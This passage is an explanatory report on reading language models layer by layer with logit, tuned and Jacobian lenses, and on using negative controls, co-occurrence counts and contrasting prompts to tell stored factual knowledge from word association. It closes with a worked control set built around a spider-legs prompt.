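# Negative controls and causal checks for layer-by-layer readings of language models: telling stored knowledge from word co-occurrence

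## How answers are decoded from a model's layers, and what else could explain them

A language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. It has a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer passes long lists of numbers to the next. Since 2020 researchers have had methods that take little compute to turn those numbers into words at every layer. Sometimes the words include the right answer to a question well before the last layer, or an unstated step toward it. Researchers often conclude from this that the model has retrieved a fact it learned in training.

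A model can also produce the right word without having stored the fact. The words in a question about the capital of France often appear near "Paris" in text, so a model that had learned only which words occur together would also answer "Paris". To tell stored knowledge from co-occurrence, researchers use negative controls, which are test cases with no fact to retrieve, and causal checks, which change the numbers inside the model and measure the effect on its answer. How much either method can establish depends on how the decoding works.

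### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Models read and write tokens: words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 of them. For every token in the prompt the model keeps one vector, which in the largest GPT-2 is a list of 1,600 numbers. This vector is the residual stream. Layers do not overwrite it. Each layer reads it, computes an update and adds the update on:

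new h = h + F(h)

Here h is the hidden state, the value of the residual stream at one layer and one token, and F is the layer's computation. Part of F is attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The rest processes each token's vector separately. The vector at the last word of a question therefore starts with little more than the identity of that word, and the layers add everything else, including any answer.

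After the last layer, the model rescales h to a standard size (normalisation, written "norm" below) and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives a score for every token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the model uses these to pick its next token.

### Lenses and probes

A lens is a method that turns a hidden state at any layer into scores over the vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. It takes the model's own last step and applies it early:

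softmax(W_U norm(h))

with h from a middle layer. This amounts to assuming that the remaining layers will add nothing. The trick has some right to work, because layers that only add to a vector have little reason to change the coordinates it is written in. In GPT-2 the earliest layers sometimes gave nonsense, then came words of the right part of speech or register, and then better guesses. After "GPT-3, an", for instance, middle layers offered "enormous" and "massive". Words of the right kind can thus turn up before the right word does, which matters a good deal for what follows. The post also warned that the lens shows only some of what a hidden state contains.

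The logit lens worked less well on some other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that its top word for BLOOM and OPT 125M was often the input token in more than half the layers. They also measured a consistent bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens favoured some vocabulary items over others, averaged across all text, by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, a small and a large model from one family, differ by only 0.0068 bits.

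Their remedy, the tuned lens, first applies a learned map to h, with a separate matrix A and constant b for each layer, so the readout becomes softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b)). They trained A and b to make the readout match the model's final output. This readout is much less biased and predicts the output better. However, that training target is a drawback when the goal is to follow the computation from layer to layer.

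Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic make this case in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. They tested the company's Claude models. On a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on identifying the planet Mars, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the model's depth onward. Their explanation is that early layers carry signals about what kind of token is coming, and a lens trained to predict the output learns to fill in the most likely token of that kind. They also found that in the first third of the model, almost all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant b. Because b is the same for every prompt, a word that it puts at the top of the list is not evidence about the question.

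The J-lens also inserts a matrix, but nobody trains it:

softmax(W_U norm(J h))

J describes how, on average, a tiny change in h at some layer and token would shift the last-layer vectors at that token and all later ones. For a single prompt, these effects form a table of derivatives called a Jacobian. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over token positions and over a thousand 128-token stretches of ordinary text to get one J per layer. If J is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula is the same as the logit lens. The top words are those that a hidden state would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

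They then tested the lenses on six sets of prompts, each with a middle step that was known but not stated. The J-lens found the middle word more reliably than the other two lenses on all six sets, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step factual questions. It was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, which they consider an advantage. Its readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers they show the predicted next token instead of the middle word.

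How far does the use of derivatives protect the J-lens from mere association? Less than one might hope. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out what the average amounts to. Write f(h) for the average of the last-layer vectors, at the present token and later ones, that follow from h. If hidden states were normally distributed, then

J = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

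which is the slope that ordinary regression would give from observing h and f(h) together. Real hidden states are not exactly normal and f is not linear. In the model Qwen3-8B the resulting errors were largest far from the output, which the paper offers as a reason for the noisy early layers. But the formula makes plain what a high score means. If the hidden state at "webs" tends, in ordinary text, to lead the model towards writing "spider" soon after, the J-lens will read "spider" there, whatever the reason for the tendency.

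Yan and colleagues also found that the readout mixes predictions of the next token or so with longer-range concepts. They tried to keep only the concepts by dropping the derivatives that link a position to itself. Next-token prediction got worse, as intended, but the average number of layer-and-token cells showing the middle concept also fell, from 18.7 to 15.0 across the six tasks, though it barely changed on two-step questions. So this method does not yet let a reader of J-lens output tell whether a listed word is a near-term prediction or a longer-range concept.

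Unlike these methods, a probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read one chosen property from hidden states, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense or which country it concerns. It does not have to map those states to the model's vocabulary. Because it is trained on true labels, a probe can pick up information that is present in the hidden state but that the model never uses. A lens has no labels to learn from, so it avoids this source of error but not the others.

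### The spider prompt

An example from Gurnee and colleagues illustrates most of the problems in this field. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues with "8". Before the answer appears, the J-lens decodes "spider" from the middle layers, a word that occurs in neither the prompt nor the output.

A stated fact has a subject, a relation and an object, as in France, capital, Paris. Answering the spider prompt appears to require two facts: which animal spins webs, and how many legs that animal has. "Spider" is the object of the first fact and the subject of the second, and researchers call such an unstated middle item the bridge entity. The decoded answer is the word that a lens or probe reads from a hidden state. Here it is first the bridge entity and then the final object. At least five things could produce this sequence, which looks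 very much like a chain of reasoning in progress.

Most people's first explanation is knowledge retrieval. This means that the model produces the object from the particular subject and relation, and that the object changes correctly when either one does. A model that retrieves would give a different number for an animal that builds dams, and a different kind of answer if asked about the spider's eyes or diet.

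Association with a cue word is a simpler explanation. "Webs" and "spins" often occur near "spider", and "spider" and "legs" often occur near "eight". If hidden states reflect lexical co-occurrence, which is how often words appear near each other regardless of how their meanings are related, "spider" and "eight" will both appear in the readout even if the model hasn't worked out the answer. There is direct evidence that the J-lens picks up such associations. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a list of words without asking about sharks, and after it had read only the first word, "shark", the readout already contained "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". The obvious way to test the spider case is to use control prompts that keep the word "webs" but change the answer.

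Another possible explanation is a preference for common answers of the right type, which requires no cue to the particular animal. "The number of legs on" calls for a small number, most likely an even one, and there are only a few candidates. A model could therefore rank "8" near the top of the list without using any knowledge of the animal. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports that when Minerva-7B was given a question about the Mona Lisa, the J-lens showed several competing painters at 16 percent of depth. At that stage the type of answer is readable, but the choice between painters is apparently still open. A researcher who checks only whether "Leonardo" is in the top ten would still count the trial as a success.

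Whether a model appears to start from common words can depend on the lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that very frequent tokens dominate the top guesses in early layers under the tuned lens but are a minority there under the logit lens, even though both lenses read the same hidden states. The paper then checks whether the tuned lens itself creates the pattern. That check is needed before drawing conclusions from a common answer.

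Models readily copy words from the prompt. Copying is easy to rule out for "spider", which is not in the prompt, but hard to rule out in many published examples, where the answer or a closely related word appears in the text. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models worked examples with systematically wrong labels, then asked them to classify a new item. Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J chose the correct label 37 percent of the time. Switching off everything after layer 16 raised this to 48 percent, and switching off only the attention components in those late layers did nearly as well. Those components were carrying wrong labels forward from the examples. A word decoded from a late layer may therefore be a copy, and a middle layer may hold a better answer than the one the model gives.

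The last possible explanation is a memorised direct link. Sentences about web-spinning animals with eight legs are common enough that a model might have learned to go straight from the wording of the question to "8". Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a route that gives the right answer but skips the claimed step. "Spider" could still be readable in the model's layers because "webs" brought it up, even if it contributed nothing to the answer.

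These explanations do not exclude each other. It seems quite likely that a large model does several of these things at once on an easy question, with association narrowing the possible answers and retrieval selecting one. The explanations are also hardest to tell apart on easy questions, because all of them predict the answer "8". The reading does not help much because, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" shows that the concepts are present but not how they are bound together. A fact differs from a cluster of related words in how its concepts are bound.

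### Negative and positive controls

Epidemiologists have long faced a similar problem. Suppose people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter. The vaccine may be protecting them, or they may already be healthier and more careful than people who don't get it. One check is to compare accidental injuries in the same two groups. The vaccine doesn't prevent these injuries, so if vaccinated people have fewer of them, something else explains the difference, and it probably affects deaths too.

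Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative controls*, established this kind of check in epidemiology. They took it from the laboratory, where biologists routinely repeat an experiment without its key ingredient, or look at an outcome that the treatment could not affect. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, restate the 2010 paper's two conditions for a valid control. The control must have no causal link to the thing under study, and it must be open to the same biases as the real comparison. Injuries meet both conditions if carefulness affects injuries as it affects deaths.

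In language models, a negative control is a test case where the claimed process cannot produce the effect, so any effect has another cause. For a claim of knowledge retrieval, that means a prompt with no fact to retrieve. The control must also share the original prompt's biases, which is easy to get wrong. A random paragraph about tax law contains no fact about spiders, and "spider" will not appear in its readout, but that doesn't support the retrieval claim because the paragraph also lacks the cue word "webs". A useful control removes the fact but keeps the cue words, the expected type of answer and preferably the grammar.

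Experiments by Gurnee and colleagues show how much a result can depend on the choice of control, although they tested attention to instructions, not factual recall. They told a model to think about a concept while copying out an unrelated sentence, and the concept appeared in the J-lens. Without the instruction the rate was about zero, but that prompt also didn't mention the concept. In an appendix, they added a condition that names the concept in the prompt but gives no instruction about it. For two of their three kinds of task, naming the concept was enough to make it appear on most trials, and the instruction to concentrate on it raised the rate only modestly. Most of the instruction's apparent effect in those tasks therefore came from mentioning the concept.

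A positive control, by contrast, is a test case where the effect is known to exist, which shows that the test can detect it. OHDSI's *Method Validity*, a chapter from an international network for research on health records, treats both positive and negative controls as questions with known answers, used to check whether a method gets them right. Without a positive control, a null result is hard to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions from each hidden state and found that the model could still do many tasks. This result was informative because they had first checked that the same removal, at its heaviest setting, brought accuracy on two-step questions close to zero.

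*Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* points out that a negative control may lack both sensitivity and specificity, and that two opposing biases can produce a null finding. The same could happen in a lens readout if "webs" raises "spider" in the list but another word in the control prompt raises a rival above it, so that the researcher records no association. Using many controls partly addresses this problem. Bots and colleagues describe a second school of practice that uses a large set of negative controls to estimate how large an effect appears when no real effect exists. They also advise deciding in advance what will count as a null result. For lens work, that would mean setting how high a word must rank and in how many layers, since a generous rule applied to dozens of layers and every token position will find almost anything.

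### Readable, retrieved, used

*MicroLens* (2026) notes that researchers have cited lens readings as evidence that multilingual models pass through English on the way to other languages, and that models resolve multi-step questions internally. Such arguments can conflate three claims that need different evidence: that a word is readable from the hidden state, that the model retrieved it as a fact, and that the model uses it to produce the answer.

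*PatchLens* (2026) and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) both note that the logit lens alone shows only that a hidden state contains readable information, which the model may or may not use.

A word can be readable in a model's layers but have little effect on its answer, and a model can use information that the readout doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Spanish passages with four kinds of task, and "Spanish" was readable at similar rates in all four. Replacing it with "French" inside the model changed the answers when the task was to name the language or reason from it. For example, when asked for a famous author in that language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. The replacement made almost no difference when the task was to continue the passage or spot a sentence in another language. In another test, the model broke lines of text at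 about the right width, which requires some record of the line's length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the same mismatch between what probes can read and what affects the output in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the hidden states at the objects changed the model's count, even though probes could barely read the count there. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90 percent accuracy, but replacing the same states did not change the model's count.

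An intervention can show that later layers use a concept without showing how the model retrieved it. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the spider prompt, and replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer to "6". This is good evidence that later layers use "spider", but it doesn't show how "spider" got into the hidden state. The word "webs" could have put it there by association alone, and later layers could still have used it to produce the right answer.

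## How word co-occurrence produces right answers, and how it differs from knowledge

If "webs" brings up "spider" by association alone, the association must come from the model's training text. Some developers publish that text, so researchers can count how often two words appear together and work out what share of factual questions can be answered correctly from those counts alone. For one widely used set of questions, the share is about 60 percent.

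### Counting words that occur together

The simplest measure is the number of times two words appear in the same stretch of text, which may be a window of a few words, a sentence or a whole document. Narrow windows mostly catch words from the same phrase, while documents also catch words that merely share a topic. Raw counts favour common words, because a common word turns up often next to everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing how often x and y appear together with how often they would if each appeared independently of the other:

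PMI(x, y) = log [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here p is the share of documents (or windows) that contain the word or the pair. A value of zero means the words appear together as often as chance predicts, and a positive value means they appear together more often.

*Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models* (Kang and Choi, 2023) gives a made-up example in which "Canada" appears 246 times with "Toronto", 19 times with "Ottawa" and 8 times with "London". Calculating PMI also requires totals, so suppose that 2,000 of 100,000 documents mention Canada. The second column below is also invented.

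| City | Documents with the city | Also with Canada | Expected by chance | PMI (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 600 | 246 | 12 | 4.36 |
| Ottawa | 60 | 19 | 1.2 | 3.98 |
| London | 3,000 | 8 | 60 | −2.91 |

Toronto ranks first on both measures, but the capital is Ottawa. If only 40 documents mentioned Ottawa, its PMI would rise to 4.57 and it would rank first on that measure, though the capital would be the same. Neither measure includes the relation being asked about, so each gives the same answer to every question about a Canadian city. Toronto is the largest city, so a researcher who asked only about largest cities would see no errors.

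Real counts are also less exact than they look, because most studies of co-occurrence rely on string matching and names are ambiguous. "Buffalo" is a city, an animal and a football team, and a text may call the team "the Bills" or just "the team". In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled the people, places and things mentioned throughout English Wikipedia and compared searches by label with searches by text string. At least 97 percent of the passages found by label were about the right entity, even in long lists of results. String matching fell to 84 percent with the standard name and to 27 percent when the search ignored capital letters and included every alias.

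### What the counts do to factual answers

Kang and Choi tested four models, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, on LAMA, a collection of facts written as sentences with the object missing. They counted how many documents in the Pile, the models' public training text, contain both the subject and the object of a fact. Their baseline takes all the objects that occur with a given relation and picks the one that shares the most documents with the subject. It got about 60 percent of the facts right, and GPT-J, the largest of the four models, did no better when choosing from the same candidates. A score of about 60 percent on LAMA is therefore weak evidence that a model does more than count co-occurrences.

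GPT-J's errors are more informative than its right answers. When asked who owns Bell Labs, it answered Google instead of Nokia, the correct answer. Google appears with Bell Labs in 5,167 documents, and Nokia in 1,744. In 38 percent of all its failures, the model chose a word that co-occurred with the subject more often than the right one did. The figure was 95 percent for facts whose object almost never appears with the subject, but a high figure is expected there because nearly any wrong answer will co-occur with the subject more often than the right one.

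Accuracy also rose with co-occurrence, including in larger models. This correlation doesn't show whether a model learned the fact or relies on co-occurrence, because both explanations predict it. Text that often mentions Ottawa and Canada together also often states which city is the capital, so a model that learned the fact would do better on frequent pairs too. To separate the two explanations, a study has to vary either how often the names appear together or how often the text states the fact, and hold the other fixed.

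Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) attempted this in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. They considered three shortcuts: repeating a sentence seen in training, choosing the object that appears most often with the wording of the question, and choosing the object that appears most often with the subject. Retraining models on altered text would have cost too much, so they estimated the effects from existing data with a standard formula from causal inference:

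P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z)

For the subject shortcut, X is whether an object is the one that appears most often with the subject, Y is whether the model predicts that object, and Z is how often the subject and object appear together, grouped into five bands. "do(X)" means setting X by intervention. The formula compares objects within each band and then averages over the bands. For example, Safari appears in 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. The counts are nearly equal, but only Apple is Safari's most frequent object.

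They also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which keep the subject and the type of answer but change the relation, so "Safari is a product of" becomes "Safari was sold to". In one of their examples, a model completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

In BERT-base, an early Google model that fills in blanks, co-occurring most often with the subject raised an object's chance of selection by 18.5 percentage points. The effect was 12.4 points for the wording of the question and 3.0 for repeated sentences. In a version of RoBERTa, a similar model, the wording had the larger effect, at 16.6 points compared with 5.8 for the subject. Untrained copies of the models showed almost no subject effect, as expected. The subject effect also varied widely between relations. Across 25 retrained versions of BERT, it was 0.01 points for occupations, 1.9 for places of birth and 57.6 for capitals. Capitals,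 a stock example in research on factual recall, were among the relations most open to this shortcut.

These estimates assume that the study measured every common cause of X and Y, which Elazar and colleagues call a strong, untestable assumption. BERT and its relatives are also small and old. Later work uses models such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers release the training text and copies of the model saved during training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the frequency of a fact strongly predicts OLMo's recall of it across languages, from early in training.

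In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) also examined the models' internal states. For some relations, a single matrix W and constant b can map a subject's hidden state s to Ws + b, a good approximation of the final state from which the model predicts the object. They used these maps to edit the subject's state and measured how often the model then gave another subject's object. The success rate had a correlation of 0.82 with average subject–object co-occurrence, and a weaker correlation with the frequency of either word alone. Editing worked almost every time once the pairs in a relation had co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B's training text, or about 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. So the pairs that co-occur often also tend to be the ones for which a linear map best captures how the model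 gets from subject to object, and a high count does not show that an answer came from co-occurrence.

Counts also don't fully determine what a model learns. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on their labelled Wikipedia. The number of passages mentioning both a fact's subject and its object tracked accuracy better than the popularity of either one did. But between checkpoints, the largest model forgot 5.2 percent of the facts that had appeared more than a thousand times in training, and learned 8 percent of those that had appeared ten times or fewer.

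### Teaching the same facts in two ways

A more direct approach is to teach a model new facts through text with and without the co-occurrence. Zhang, Li and Wu did this in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS in 2024. They invented 20 pairs of facts, such as that Copperton is the capital of Andoria and that Copperton is famous for lions. In the Narrative version, ten differently worded sentences state each fact outright. The Referencing version identifies the right object only indirectly. To convey that Paris is the capital of France, for example, it would say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then that the capital of France is coloured green. "Paris" appears no more often with "France" than the other cities do, so a model can't learn the fact by tracking only which names occur together.

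After further training LLaMA 3 and Gemma models on one version or the other, they computed two ratios. The comparison ratio divides the probability of the right object by that of a wrong object of the same type. The negation ratio divides the probability of the right object after "The capital city of France is" by its probability after "The capital city of France is not". Narrative training gave very high comparison ratios but a negation ratio very close to 1, so inserting "not" made almost no difference. After Referencing training, the same models gave the right object a clearly higher probability without "not" than with it, which suggests that the Narrative result does not come from a general inability to handle "not".

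The tests of generalisation point the same way. These are the accuracies for LLaMA 3 8B, in percent:

| Test | Example | Narrative | Referencing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple question | Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100 | 100 |
| Multiple choice | The same, with options | 58.2 | 98.8 |
| Reverse question | Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| Indirect reasoning | Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0 | 84.0 |
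| Two-step question | Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8 | 92.5 |

The two models look identical on the simple question, the type used in most studies of factual recall. Part of the multiple-choice gain may come from format, since several candidates also appear side by side in Referencing passages. This similarity in format would hardly explain the two-step result.

To find where each kind of learning was stored, they undid the training one layer at a time, starting from either end of the model, and measured the drop in accuracy. Simple questions depended on changes in the middle layers after Narrative training, and on changes in the lowest third of the layers after Referencing training. Multiple-choice questions depended on the lowest third after both kinds of training.

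The study located changes to the model's weights, whereas a lens reads hidden states, which carry the results of earlier layers upward. Its findings therefore don't support a rule for lens users that early layers hold facts and middle layers hold associations. Which layers learn the co-occurrences can also change. When Zhang and colleagues allowed only the lowest layers to change during Narrative training, the model generalised no better, which they attribute to those layers learning the co-occurrences instead. Resetting the upper two-thirds of the layers after training and then training again raised two-step accuracy from 38.8 to 51.2 percent. The experiments cover only further training of pretrained models on two kinds of text, and initial training on ordinary text could work differently.

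### When the context decides

General knowledge of how things work needs a different kind of test from facts about named places. EWoK, which Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWOK)*, uses pairs of contexts and pairs of target sentences. A piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in context C₁ and right in context C₂. The targets are that the piano is right of Ali (T₁) and that it is left of Ali (T₂). A model gets full marks only if

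P(T₁ | C₁) > P(T₁ | C₂) and P(T₂ | C₂) > P(T₂ | C₁)

Each target is true in one context and false in the other, so a target's frequency in training text doesn't help a model answer correctly. In many items, the two contexts contain the same words in a different order.

The first version had 4,374 items in 11 areas, from social relations to the behaviour of materials. The best of 20 open models scored 0.80, people scored 0.95, and guessing gives 0.5. Those models date from 2024, so the gap is not an estimate for current ones, but the pattern of errors is still informative. Areas in which a simple word-association baseline did well were also easier for the models, but not for people. Replacing the names and objects in the sentences, which should not matter, changed the accuracy of two models by 7 points and that of people by 2. A correlation with the baseline doesn't prove that the models relied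 on association, but a model that used only the situation described would have little reason to show either pattern.

### Whether the contrast is empty

One objection to this line of work is that a language model's knowledge is not distinct from word co-occurrence. The model learns by predicting the next token, so everything in its weights comes from which tokens appear with which others. If it answers "Ottawa", that is because "Ottawa" tended to follow words like "the capital of Canada is" in its training text. On this view, knowledge is co-occurrence involving more words.

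Everything a language model learns from text is co-occurrence, if the term covers patterns of any length and complexity. But the term would then apply equally to a model with a perfect table of facts. Knowledge differs from word association in what the answer depends on, not in how the model learned it. A pupil may learn a capital by hearing one sentence many times and still know it. A model that relies on subject–object association in effect uses p(object | subject), so replacing "capital" with "largest city" doesn't change its answer. Retrieving a fact requires something like p(object | subject, relation).

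A single training run can produce both kinds of dependence, one after the other. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil is larger, but France appears more often in the training text. At many points in training, they measured how well the frequency of each name, its position in the question and the true values predicted the model's choices. At the first available checkpoint of OLMo-2 32B, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included 8 of the 9 that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong. On country area, the true values began to predict the choices after about 400 billion tokens. They never did so for the 1B and 7B models, which kept choosing by position.

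They also trained small models from scratch and evened out how often each country appeared. This made the frequency phase much weaker, so the uneven frequencies had helped cause it. The study covers how common single names are, not how often pairs appear together, and it shows which facts about the question predict the answer but not the mechanism. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) reports a similar shift for pairs. Transformers learning to connect words with descriptions of a scene followed co-occurrence at first, but their later gains no longer tracked it. In an LSTM, an older type of network, the link to co-occurrence kept growing while performance barely improved.

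If knowledge is a matter of what the answer depends on, neither a single prompt nor a single decoded answer can demonstrate it.

### Working criteria

Researchers use four tests to tell knowledge from co-occurrence, usually one or two at a time. The answer should depend on the subject, it should depend on the relation, it should stay the same when the question is reworded, and the model should be able to use the fact in further inference. Passing some of these tests alone is weak evidence of knowledge. For example, a program that always answers with the word that appears most often with the subject would give different answers for Canada and France, and rewording the question wouldn't change them. It would fail only the relation and inference tests.

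An answer can also depend on the subject only through the subject's name. Elazar and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses Rome as Enrico Fermi's birthplace because the name is Italian. They consider such a guess reasonable when the training text lacks the fact, but it is not recall. This is one reason to sort test items by the source of the answer. The name may also lead the model to an answer about someone or something else. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) decoded a fragment of "whistleblowing" for the actor Rolf Thommessen, apparently because a law firm with that surname is known for whistleblowing work.

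In their main experiment, they built a version of the J-lens from sentences of the form "X is known for", which name no relation, and applied it to OLMo-3-7B. The results depended heavily on the relation being tested. For cities, the right country was among the lens's top five words 71 percent of the time, but for people, the father's name was there 1 percent of the time. So a lens can show the right object before the model has processed any question about it.

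Even right answers that depend on both subject and relation can come from adding two associations, such as one with a country and one with "capital". Rohweder and colleagues took 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which the model correctly named both cities. They approximated the model's computation as the sum of a constant for the relation and a term that depends on the country. The constant alone produced no capitals. Adding a country term computed from "is known for" produced 7, and adding one computed from the question about largest cities produced 12. Whether this counts as retrieval is debatable. Both results also fall well short of the model's 22, though some of the gap may only reflect a crude approximation.

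Changing the relation in a prompt also needs care, because the correct answer may stay the same. For example, many people work in the country where they were born. Elazar and colleagues therefore wrote new sentences instead of borrowing them from other relations.

If a model's answer stays the same when the question is reworded, that mainly rules out memorised sentences, and the way researchers mark answers can make them look more stable than they are. When Rohweder and colleagues asked which university a person attended, the model's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. Standard marking checks only the first token, so it counts this as correct whenever the institution's name begins with that word. A model could therefore pass under every wording without distinguishing one university from another.

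The sharpest disagreement is over whether a model must be able to draw inferences from a fact to count as knowing it. Zhang and colleagues treat wide generalisation as the mark of a true factual association. But before any extra training, LLaMA 3 8B correctly answered 81.3 percent of single questions in a set of recent real-world facts and only 27.4 percent of the multi-step questions built on them. It seems odd to conclude that the model lacked most of the facts it could state. Retrieving a fact and combining it with another may be separate abilities. If so, success on multi-step questions is good evidence of knowledge, but failure is only weak evidence against it.

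Few models will clearly pass or clearly fail all four tests. In the small models that Chan and colleagues studied, accuracy stayed higher when the right answer was the more frequent name, even late in training, when the true values already predicted most choices. A yes-or-no verdict would miss this partial dependence on frequency, so it is more useful to measure, for each relation separately, how much the answer changes when the subject or relation changes and how much it still follows the counts.

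## Prompts that keep the cue words and change the answer

Contrasting prompts can measure how much a model's answer depends on the subject, the relation and the surrounding words. They either keep the words that might suggest the answer by association and change the correct answer, or change those words and keep the correct answer. If the words stay the same and the model's answer changes to the new correct one, those words alone can't have produced it. If the model repeats the original answer, it may be relying on association, but a badly chosen prompt can give the same result.

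### A control set for the spider prompt

Researchers have used six main designs. Four change the question's subject, its relation, the roles that two things play in it, or whether it contains a "not". The other two put a misleading word or a false statement in front of the unchanged question. The table applies all six to the spider prompt, using examples written for this report rather than items from a published test.

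| Design | Prompt | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is | 8 |
| Changed subject | The number of legs on the insect caught in webs is | 6 |
| Changed subject, without "insect" | The number of legs on the animal that gets caught in webs is | 6 |
| Changed cue words, same answer | The number of legs on the animal with pincers and a stinging tail is | 8 |
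| Changed relation (bad control) | The number of eyes on the animal that spins webs is | 8 |
| Changed relation (better control) | The number of wings on the animal that spins webs is | 0 |
| Reversed roles, first version | A spider is chasing a beetle. The number of legs on the chaser is | 8 |
| Reversed roles, second version | A beetle is chasing a spider. The number of legs on the chaser is | 6 |
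| Negation | Of the spider and the ant, the one that does not spin webs has this many legs: | 6 |
| Misleading word | Ant? The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is | 8 |
| False statement | Spiders have six legs. The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is | 8 from memory, 6 from the context |

The insect prompt keeps "webs", "legs" and the grammar, so a model that goes from "webs" to "spider" to "8" will get it wrong. But "insect" often occurs near "six legs", so a model could get the right answer through a different association. Replacing "insect" with "animal" removes that cue but makes the question vaguer. Both versions are worth running, because if a model gets only the "insect" version right, association is still a good explanation.

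Changing the relation from legs to eyes doesn't change the correct answer, because most spiders have eight of each. Asking about wings is better, because the answer is zero. A model might still answer "2" or "4", since questions about the number of wings usually concern animals that have some. Even then, a clear fall in "8" would show that the relation had some effect.

Each contrast also needs a positive control. If the model answers incorrectly when asked directly how many legs a fly has, we can't attribute its failure on the insect prompt to the word "webs".

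### Measuring the difference between contrasts

Checking only whether "8" is at the top of the readout misses partial changes. A finer measure compares the two candidate answers at every layer. For a prompt x and a layer ℓ, let

D_ℓ(x) = log p_ℓ(8 | x) − log p_ℓ(6 | x)

where p_ℓ is the probability that the lens gives at the prompt's last token. Then subtract the value for the contrasting prompt from the value for the original:

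C_ℓ = D_ℓ(original) − D_ℓ(contrast)

D is positive when the readout favours 8 over 6. C, the difference between contrasts, is positive when D is larger for the spider than for the insect, and zero when changing the animal doesn't change D.

These invented numbers show one layer of two models, one driven by association and one by retrieval:

| Model and prompt | log p(8) | log p(6) | D |
|---|---|---|---|
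| Association, spider | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Association, insect | −1.2 | −2.9 | 1.7 |
| Retrieval, spider | −1.0 | −3.0 | 2.0 |
| Retrieval, insect | −3.4 | −1.6 | −1.8 |

Both models score 2.0 on the original prompt. C is 2.0 − 1.7 = 0.3 for the association-driven model and 2.0 − (−1.8) = 3.8 for the retrieval-driven model.

Suppose that the lens adds 2.5 to the score of "8" on every prompt, which is realistic given the bias that Belrose and colleagues measured in the logit lens. Softmax turns scores into log-probabilities by subtracting the same amount from every token's score, so each D rises by 2.5. For the retrieval-driven model, D on the insect prompt becomes 0.7, and the readout ranks 8 above 6 for both animals. Someone looking only at the top answer would conclude that the model doesn't distinguish the two animals. But C is (2.0 + 2.5) − (−1.8 + 2.5), which is still 3.8, because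 the fixed preference cancels.

The subtraction also removes whatever "webs" adds to the score of "8", as long as it adds the same amount in both prompts. It does not remove the effects of words that appear in only one prompt. "Spins" could raise the score of "8" in the original, or "insect" could raise the score of "6" in the contrast, and either would increase C without any retrieval. In real models the cancellation is only approximate, because normalisation rescales each hidden state by a different factor before the lens computes its scores.

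One way to judge whether C is large enough to count is to compute it for pairs that differ only in wording, such as the original and "The animal that spins webs has this many legs:". The correct answer is 8 in both, so any difference between them is noise from the phrasing, and a contrast should clearly exceed that noise.

### Changing the subject or the relation

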